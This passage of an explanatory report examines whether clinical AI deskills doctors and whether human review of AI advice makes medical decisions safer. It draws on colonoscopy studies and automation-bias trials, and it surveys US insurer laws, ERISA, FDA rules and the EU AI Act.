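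The earlier and later patients may also have differed. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study does not make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to an examination without AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they did not know why 37% of the patients were having the examination. They also had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped show whether the doctors were rushing.

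The examinations with the software give another reason for doubt. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which such software raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If the Polish doctors had changed only in how they worked unaided, they should have found more growths with the software than they used to find without it. They found slightly fewer, although the difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection both with and without the software.

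Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently. They suspect that in many trials the doctors in the comparison group had also used the software on other days and become worse without it, which would make the software look more useful than it is. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the comparison doctors in each trial had used AI.

The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, so the women account for about two-thirds of the total fall. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

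Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Lack of practice is a poor explanation, since they did almost as many unaided examinations after the change as before it. A change of habit is more plausible. In an earlier experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less when software marked growths. Doctors used to waiting for a marker may keep waiting when they work without the software. If so, they have become less attentive, and attention may return faster than a lost skill.

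In a letter the journal later published, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may be shifting some effort from watching for growths to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. That would be worthwhile, but the Polish study did not measure whether it happened. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that the study may have missed part of the loss because it did not count sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the effect could be larger for these lesions, since spotting them takes more mental effort. They describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

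### Later studies found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

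| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while the software was on. They seem to have kept part of that gain afterwards, but the lasting gain disappears when the analysis adjusts for which doctors did the examinations. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after the software was gone, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. A small loss is possible, but a loss as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely, at least on this measure.

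Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues think study design may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Deskilling might therefore be real but temporary. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 mm, which the Polish study counted.

The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer after the software was removed. The group's last phase also came about 17 months after its first, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve with practice anyway. Their unchanged rate could therefore mean that the software did no harm, or that it slowed their learning.

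A Japanese study led by Taishi Okumura followed 53 doctors for three years while they worked both with and without such software. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in their unaided examinations, and those with low rates showed no significant change. Over three years, doctors could improve for many reasons other than using the software.

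Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the examinations without the software and only 0.7% of those with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 47 cancers, averaging about 2 cm across, so the software was unlikely to affect whether a doctor saw them. The team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in ways it had not measured.

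### Trainees, and skills closer to test ordering

Cottingham (2026) describes three ways researchers think never-skilling could happen. Students may never learn to reason through a case because the software supplies the answer. They may not learn when to trust the software and when to check it, and they may stop noticing when they are unsure. But Monnerat cautions in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that nobody has yet shown directly that AI causes never-skilling in clinical trainees.

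In contrast, a 2025 retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, cited by Okumura's team, reports that trainees who learned colonoscopy with the software did better in their later examinations. A retrospective study can't easily separate the effect of the software from other differences between groups of trainees.

A randomised trial outside medicine, described by Lenharo, makes the concern about beginners more credible. Researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic programming task and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used it scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Those with the assistant did especially badly on finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise it. The trial shows that they learned less, but because it covered a single task, it doesn't show whether people lose skills they already have.

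Direct evidence is also scarce for the skills that doctors use when they decide on tests. Berzin and Topol write that skills have already faded with automated reading of ECGs. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Germenis describes a randomised trial in which doctors who could consult a language model reasoned no better than doctors with ordinary reference works, while the model alone did better than either group. That trial could not detect deskilling because it tested doctors while they had the model. Researchers would have to let some doctors work with the model for months, take it away, and then give everyone new cases.

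The Choosing Wisely trials provide the closest evidence on test ordering. An unplanned analysis hinted that doctors had learned from the warning about PSA tests. It may matter that the doctors still made the decision and were only warned against it. Doctors may learn much less from a system that fills in the order for them.

### When a lost skill matters

Doctors most obviously need the skill when the software is unavailable. An emergency department whose computers fail still has to decide which patients with chest pain to test. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", according to Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* Doctors who are uncomfortable without the software may still be able to make the decision.

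Unusual patients are a more common problem. In an opinion article, *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) argue that clinicians who depend on prompts become good at matching patients to familiar patterns but struggle with anyone who does not fit. They accept that systematic evidence is limited. But the UCLA patient with the new pancreas was one such case, because a doctor had to recognise that the rule on repeat blood-sugar tests did not suit that patient.

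Someone also has to notice when the software is wrong. While the thyroid prompt in Boston was broken, many patients would be tested only if a doctor remembered to order the test. A doctor who had learned to order it only when prompted would have had no reason to think anything was missing.

### The case for letting some skills go

Some skills are not worth preserving. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, told the same conference that he used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years the technology improved, and surgeons can now treat many of those complications without open surgery.

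*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares AI in medicine with calculators in schools, which people in the 1960s expected to ruin children's mathematics. Schools adapted and kept the core skills. The paper argues that this comparison may be too reassuring, because AI is taking over judgement and interpretation as well as calculation. A calculator's answer is also easy to check, whereas a doctor who follows advice to skip a test may never learn whether the advice was right.

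Giving up a skill makes sense when a tool does the job better and is nearly always available. The colonoscopy figures allow a rough estimate of how available it must be. If the software raises a doctor's detection rate by 8 points when it is on, as in the pooled trials, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland, patients as a group gain when it is on for more than 43% of examinations. But if the comparison doctors in those trials had also become 6 points worse, the true gain is only 2 points, and the software would have to be on for more than 75% of examinations. In Poland it was on for 53% in the later period.

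An average like this can obscure which patients are worse off. If a doctor moved from a hospital with the software to one without it, patients there would be affected by the doctor's lower unaided rate without ever having benefited from the software.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

"There is no established solution against deskilling right now," Mori told Lenharo. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some hospitals are nevertheless adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

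A popular proposal is for clinicians to commit to a decision before they see the software's answer. They would still practise making decisions, and would get immediate feedback whenever the software disagreed. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Experienced clinicians typically relied on their own judgement and used AI to check a decision they had already made. The interviews show that this approach appeals to clinicians, but the researchers did not measure whether it preserves skill.

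Deciding first may also make good advice less useful. The Maastricht doctors, who saw the risk score only after drawing up a preliminary plan, almost never changed that plan. The melanoma clinicians thought inexperienced colleagues would benefit most from seeing the AI's answer first, but would also be the most likely to rely on it too much and miss its errors.

Van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov, and El Tarhouny and Farghaly all recommend regular sessions without AI. But in the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the software after it was introduced. If the software caused the fall in detection, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Sessions designed for practice might do better, especially if doctors work through recorded cases and then find out what they missed. Using recorded cases would also avoid withholding a useful tool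 from real patients.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This could reveal a problem in a department, though it would not preserve skill by itself. It is much less practical for individual doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and 820 after, whereas the Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after.

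Test ordering has no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate, so a hospital would first have to decide what to measure. It could ask doctors to record their estimate of each patient's risk before seeing the software's, then compare both with the patient's outcome, much as the Maastricht researchers did. This would also give doctors regular practice in estimating risk, although selective labels would limit the feedback on patients who never have the test.

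## Does having a person check the algorithm make decisions safer?

Hospitals and insurers often respond to worries about software by having a person review its decisions, who can correct mistakes before they affect patients. Some of these reviews are a formality. Cigna's doctors, for example, signed batches of refusals in seconds. But even a conscientious reviewer can make decisions worse by overturning correct ones.

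Whether review helps depends on the share of cases the software gets wrong (e), the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects (c), and the share of the software's correct decisions that the reviewer spoils (s). Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s

A reviewer who rarely overturns correct decisions can still add more errors than they remove, because the software may make far more correct decisions than wrong ones. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 (5%) wrong. The reviewer corrects 30% of the 50 errors but wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions. That fixes 15 errors and creates 19, so the total rises from 50 to 54.

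The same reviewer would be useful with worse software and harmful with better software:

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Fixed | Created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

These totals count every error equally. In the earlier threshold example, missing a disease did ten times as much harm as treating someone needlessly. Using that ratio, if all 15 corrections restore scans that the software wrongly withheld and all 19 new errors are needless scans, review prevents 150 units of harm and causes 19. If reviewers instead cancel 15 needless scans and 19 necessary ones, review prevents 15 units and causes 190. A hospital might therefore let reviewers add tests freely but require a second opinion before they cancel one.

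The ratio of ten is invented. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) inferred from radiologists' recommendations that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. At that ratio, restoring 15 scans would still outweigh ordering 19 needless ones.

A hospital can't calculate these quantities from its own records. The records would show that the reviewer changed 34 decisions in 1,000, but not that 19 of those changes made the decision worse. Researchers can measure these quantities by giving reviewers cases with a known answer.

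### How often reviewers catch wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

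| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column gives c, and s is 100% minus the middle column. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the experiment, the very experienced group would fix about 137 errors in 1,000 mammograms and introduce 124 new ones. The inexperienced group would fix 59 and introduce 142. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, even the very experienced group would fix 23 errors and introduce 168.

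Some of these errors may have been by only one grade and made little difference to the patient. The experiment also had no group of radiologists working without AI, so it can't show how they would have rated the same mammograms unaided.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery, on 20 brain scans. On the scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave 19 of 30 ratings as "unremarkable" without AI, but only seven when they could see the false alarms. The very experienced readers gave 19 both times. Nine readers are too few to establish that experience protects people from being misled by AI, and in the mammogram experiment it protected them only partly.

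False alarms lead to overtesting and false all-clears to undertesting. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when AI wrongly cleared mammograms with cancer, the typical reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancers, which left them with less evidence for overruling the software.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average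 and the others 84.9%, a gap that grew to 14 percentage points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted the model. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers planted the errors, so the result mainly reflects how doctors respond to bad advice.

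Such experiments may not predict what happens in a clinic. They make the AI wrong in 30% to 50% of cases and involve no patient whose appearance might contradict it. In a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not tell apart notes by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, including what the notes said about ordering tests. This suggests the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a mistake. The clinical officers in Nairobi, by contrast, seldom followed the tool's sound warnings in full.

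### Doctors with AI, and AI without doctors

Most trials test whether doctors make better decisions with AI. Researchers also have to score the AI alone to find out whether the doctor improves its decisions.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let half the physicians use GPT-4. The researchers scored the diagnosis, the evidence for it and the next steps, such as tests. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, later tested 70 clinicians with a version of GPT-4 that analyses the case independently, then presents its answer alongside the doctor's with a critique of both. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease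 before and after seeing answers from CORA, a system that looks up and cites medical sources.

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The rows use different scores, so comparisons between rows mean little. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the 2-point gain from GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. That trial is now dated, and 14 of its 50 physicians had used a language model at most once before. The two later trials found clear gains for doctors who used AI. Doctors with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of the three trials, although in the trial by Everett and colleagues the difference could be due to chance.

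Chanda and colleagues report the counts needed for the review arithmetic. CORA was right in 644 of 736 cases and wrong in 92. The doctors' final answers corrected 31 of its errors, so c was 34%. But they were wrong in 67 cases that CORA had right, so s was 10%, and the number of right answers fell from 644 to 608. In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's. The AI helped the doctors a good deal, but their final answers were still less accurate than its own. The cases were multiple-choice questions from public collections, which CORA may have seen in training, so it might do less well with real patients.

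Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found the same pattern in 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

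The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review will tend to add less as models improve. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

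A trial with a much newer model shows that doctors still have something to contribute. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 American generalists real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. The generalists wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but scored lower than many AI systems alone, partly because they often left out the model's good suggestions. Adding those suggestions would have made their plans better than both the AI's plans and the ones they actually wrote.

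Wu and colleagues also found that most of the severe errors AI systems made were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. Reviewers have trouble catching omissions because, when they read a sensible list of four tests, they have to think of the missing fifth unaided.

### Why a good second opinion may not help

Agarwal and colleagues investigated why accurate advice helps doctors so little. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI model's probability for each abnormality. The model, from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but, on average, no closer to the verdict of a panel of five experts. Seeing the clinical history moved them about 4% closer to that verdict.

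The average includes both gains and losses. Radiologists were more accurate with the AI's help when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated its estimate as independent of theirs when both came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 50%, then sees a faint shadow and raises it to 60%. The AI also gives 60%, based on the same shadow. If she counts this as separate evidence, she will arrive at 69%, although she has learned almost nothing new.

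### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Pop-up warnings let software check a doctor's decisions, but the check fails if the doctor stops reading them. Alert fatigue develops when most warnings are false alarms. About seven in eight patients flagged by Epic's original sepsis model at Michigan did not have sepsis, so a nurse who dismissed every flag unread would usually have been right. This habit would save time on an ordinary day, but the nurse would also dismiss the warnings for patients who did have sepsis.

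The override rate, the share of warnings after which a doctor goes ahead anyway, varies widely for warnings about tests. In the Cedars-Sinai study, doctors ignored every Choosing Wisely warning in 94% of the hospital stays compared, though this is a share of stays, not of warnings. In the UCLA trial, doctors overrode the pop-up about repeat blood-sugar tests only about once for every five patients.

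A hospital cannot tell from a high override rate alone whether doctors are ignoring good advice. If nine in ten warnings are wrong, a doctor who reads each one carefully should override 90% of them. A tired doctor who dismisses 90% at random would have the same rate but would miss nine-tenths of the useful warnings. To tell the two doctors apart, the hospital has to check a sample of overrides against the patients' records.

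### Do explanations help reviewers?

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together, even though a reviewer who sees the software's reasons could in principle spot a bad one.

An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases in which the doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of CORA's citations seemed to support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. Doctors also accepted correct advice more often when a citation seemed to support it (77% against 34%). The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in them.

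*AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a suggested diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

Telling doctors where to look may work better than giving them reasons. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to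 13.9 points. The trial can't show which part of the display helped. The signal may also work less well on natural errors than on planted ones, because models that share a weakness could all give the same mistake a good rating.

### Where to put the person

Researchers have most often tested arrangements in which a person approves every case. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Approving every case also takes a lot of time. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment took about 2.8 minutes per patient, so 1,000 patients would take about 47 hours.

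**Sending only uncertain cases to radiologists.** Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate which X-rays should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI's answer. For cloudy patches in the lung, the best division would have sent radiologists at most about half of the cases, usually without the AI's answer. This would have reduced errors and working time compared with having radiologists read every X-ray.

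That result comes from a calculation rather than a trial of the arrangement. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided a task between people and AI in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. The main danger is that no person sees the mistakes the AI makes confidently. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* adds that if sorting gives a radiologist a pile of scans with more cancer than usual, she may unconsciously change how readily she calls a scan abnormal.

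**Deciding before seeing the AI's advice.** Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view, especially if it came with an explanation. Doctors who decide first should therefore be better at resisting wrong advice, but they may, like the doctors in Maastricht, make less use of good advice.

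Everett and colleagues compared showing doctors the AI's analysis before they decided with showing it afterwards. Overall scores were 3 points higher when doctors saw the analysis first, but this difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 16. Among doctors who decided first, seeing the AI's analysis raised the score for these parts in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so doctors who deferred to it had an advantage in the trial.

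The order of answering also affected the model. When doctors entered their diagnoses first, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of them in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the doctor's answer until the model has answered.

A hospital could also collect independent diagnoses from people and AI and combine them with a formula, so that neither reviews the other's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses on about 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI were more accurate than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Breast screening would suit this method because two radiologists already read each mammogram, and AI can replace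 one of them.

In a sample audit, the software decides alone and experts later check a random selection of its decisions. Unlike the other arrangements, this one does not seem to have been tested in a trial. Suppose software decides 10,000 cases a year and experts spend half an hour on each of 200. That takes 100 hours, while a 2.8-minute look at every case would take 467. If the experts find ten errors in the sample, the true error rate is probably between about 2% and 9%, so the audit can reveal a serious fault but not a small one. It does almost nothing for patients outside the sample unless the hospital acts on what it finds. To check decisions against test results, the hospital may also have to do some of the tests, like the random scans suggested earlier.

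### How reviewers change with experience

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, whereas a hospital doctor may see thousands of recommendations. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) describe how, over time, doctors may increasingly follow the software, increasingly ignore it, or learn when it is right. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with such changes.

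As a reviewer comes to trust the software, she can miss more of its errors but also introduce fewer of her own. Suppose that, for the reviewer in the first example, c falls from 30% to 20% and s falls from 2% to 0.5%. In 1,000 cases, she now fixes ten errors and creates about five. Her review now removes more errors than it adds, even though she misses 40 of the software's 50 errors instead of 35.

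In many trials, doctors see the software's advice for a random selection of their cases. What they learn from it can then affect how they handle their other cases. In the UCLA trial, for example, a doctor who had seen the pop-up might have ordered fewer repeat tests for comparison patients too, which would make the pop-up look less effective than it was.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design they call a stepped double wedge. Some doctors have the software throughout the trial and some never do. Others start using it at staggered dates, and others stop at staggered dates. In the sixth month, for instance, researchers could make these comparisons:

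- Doctors who have just started, against those who never had it, to measure the immediate effect.
- Doctors who have had it from the beginning, against those who have just started, to measure the effect of habit.
- Doctors who have just lost it, against those who never had it, to measure any loss or gain of skill.

The lasting effect of the software is the sum of its immediate effect and the effect of habit. If the software at first raises the share of correct decisions by 5 percentage points but habit then lowers it by 8, the share ends up 3 points lower than it would be without the software. A one-day trial would measure only the initial gain.

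The design needs more doctors because it spreads them over many small groups. It also can't show why a benefit fades, since it can fade in the same way whether doctors trust the software too much or ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the doctors to find out. They also assume that the software stays the same throughout, which would be hard to guarantee for a language model whose maker updates it every few months.

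## When does the law require a human decision, and who is liable for errors?

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that human review makes decisions safer, and they have acted on that assumption more for insurers than for hospitals. In several American states, a clinician must make the final decision when an insurer refuses a test as medically unnecessary. When hospital software advises a doctor against ordering the same test, American law provides much less guidance on how carefully the doctor must check the advice.

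### Refusals by American insurers

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions, though software may still approve requests. The law covers reviews both before and after treatment.

Other states followed with different wording. Maryland's law resembles California's. Nebraska's law forbids only using AI as the sole basis for a refusal, so an insurer there can rely heavily on software as long as the refusal also has some other basis. Texas forbids using automated systems to make a refusal, even "partly".

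Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. CMS explained that year that a plan breaks this requirement if it uses an algorithm that relies on a larger data set instead. CMS later proposed a further rule on AI but left it out of the final regulations for 2026.

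| Law | Limit on software | What human review means |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | May not refuse, delay or change care | A competent clinician considers the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Texas SB 815 | May not make a refusal, wholly or partly | The reviewer must offer the patient's doctor a chance to discuss the case first |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The reviewer may not rely solely on any other source's recommendation | The insurer's medical director reviews each refusal and uses independent judgement |
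| Medicare Advantage rules | May assist, but may not replace the patient's own circumstances | A clinician with relevant expertise reviews each refusal before the plan issues it |

None of these laws sets a minimum time for the review, though they do set deadlines. California normally gives insurers five business days to answer a request, and Medicare Advantage plans have had seven days since January 2026. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each refusal, the average at Cigna, could hardly consider the patient's history, which California requires. But a regulator would need the insurer's internal records to prove that the doctor hadn't done so.

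The laws also don't restrict most of EviCore's method, because its software only approves requests and passes the rest to staff. A patient could still argue that a low score "delays" care under California's law or "partly" causes a refusal under Texas's.

### What ERISA takes away

Many patients can't use the state laws. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most health plans that private employers provide. Under ERISA, state insurance law still binds an insurer that sells a policy to an employer. It does not apply to self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself, even when a company such as Cigna runs the plan. About two-thirds of American workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans.

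ERISA regulations require some human review, but mainly on appeal. The person who decides the appeal must not be the one who made the first decision, and must consult a suitably trained health professional if the refusal rested on a medical judgement. Few patients appeal, so most refusals never get this review.

ERISA also limits what a patient can win. Suppose a plan wrongly refuses a $1,500 scan, and the patient is later paralysed by a tumour that the scan would have shown. She can sue for the $1,500 and perhaps her legal fees, but not for the paralysis. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that patients can't escape this limit by suing under state law. The limit applies to plans that employers buy from insurers as well as to self-insured ones.

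To get round part of the problem, the law professor Jennifer Oliva has proposed that states regulate coverage software as a product, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates risky medical devices. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes the proposal with approval. Vendors would have to validate an algorithm before selling it and monitor it afterwards, and patients could sue the vendors. Because these duties would fall on the vendor and not on the health plan, ERISA might not block them.

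Oliva accepts that courts could disagree. Monahan reports that, even if they do, Oliva expects state rules to apply to every kind of plan except self-insured ones. That may be too optimistic for Medicare Advantage plans, because a separate federal law overrides most state standards for them.

### Federal pressure on state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and he asked for a draft federal law to override them. An executive order can't cancel a state statute without an act of Congress or a court ruling. In May 2026 KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) still listed AI legislation in Congress as something to watch.

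The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 normally protects state insurance regulation from being overridden by federal statutes that don't specifically concern insurance. A general federal law on AI might therefore leave SB 1120 in force, but Congress could remove this protection with a single clause. Arizona's law may be the safest of the state laws because it regulates what the medical director does, whether or not software is used.

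### When hospital software counts as a medical device

The FDA regulates medical devices, and some software counts as one. Since 2016, federal law has exempted decision support that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
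4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

An order form with the Ottawa ankle rules built in should easily meet all the conditions. A model that reads ECGs to detect weak hearts fails the first condition, and a chatbot that advises patients fails the third. Insurers' coverage software is mostly exempt too, but because the law treats claims processing as administration.

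In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly and treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease. In January 2026 the agency said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. It also relaxed its position on some risk scores. Software for urgent decisions, such as sepsis alerts, generally remains a device because clinicians have no time to review its reasoning.

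The fourth condition is met if a doctor could check the software, whether or not doctors actually do. In the experiments on automation bias, many doctors accepted wrong advice even when the image that contradicted it was in front of them. A developer can therefore avoid FDA review by relying on a human check that may not work well.

California lawmakers have considered placing a duty on the hospital instead. The July 2026 version of the bill, AB 1979, would require hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians who receive advice from software can still exercise independent judgement, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and the board took a neutral position.

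A federal anti-discrimination rule covers most hospitals and insurers because they receive federal health money. Since May 2025 they have had to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule covers paper formulas as well as software. A diligent search would have found the old kidney equation but could have missed the cost model that underestimated Black patients' needs, because that model did not use race as an input. The rule's general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model, but someone has to discover the problem before the ban can be enforced.

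### Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems that triage emergency patients or set the price of health insurance, and AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, which covers most diagnostic software. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

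The duty does not require someone to approve every decision. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. A hospital could in principle satisfy Article 14 with good monitoring and a working off switch.

The oversight duty does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment delayed it from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems such as emergency triage, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices.

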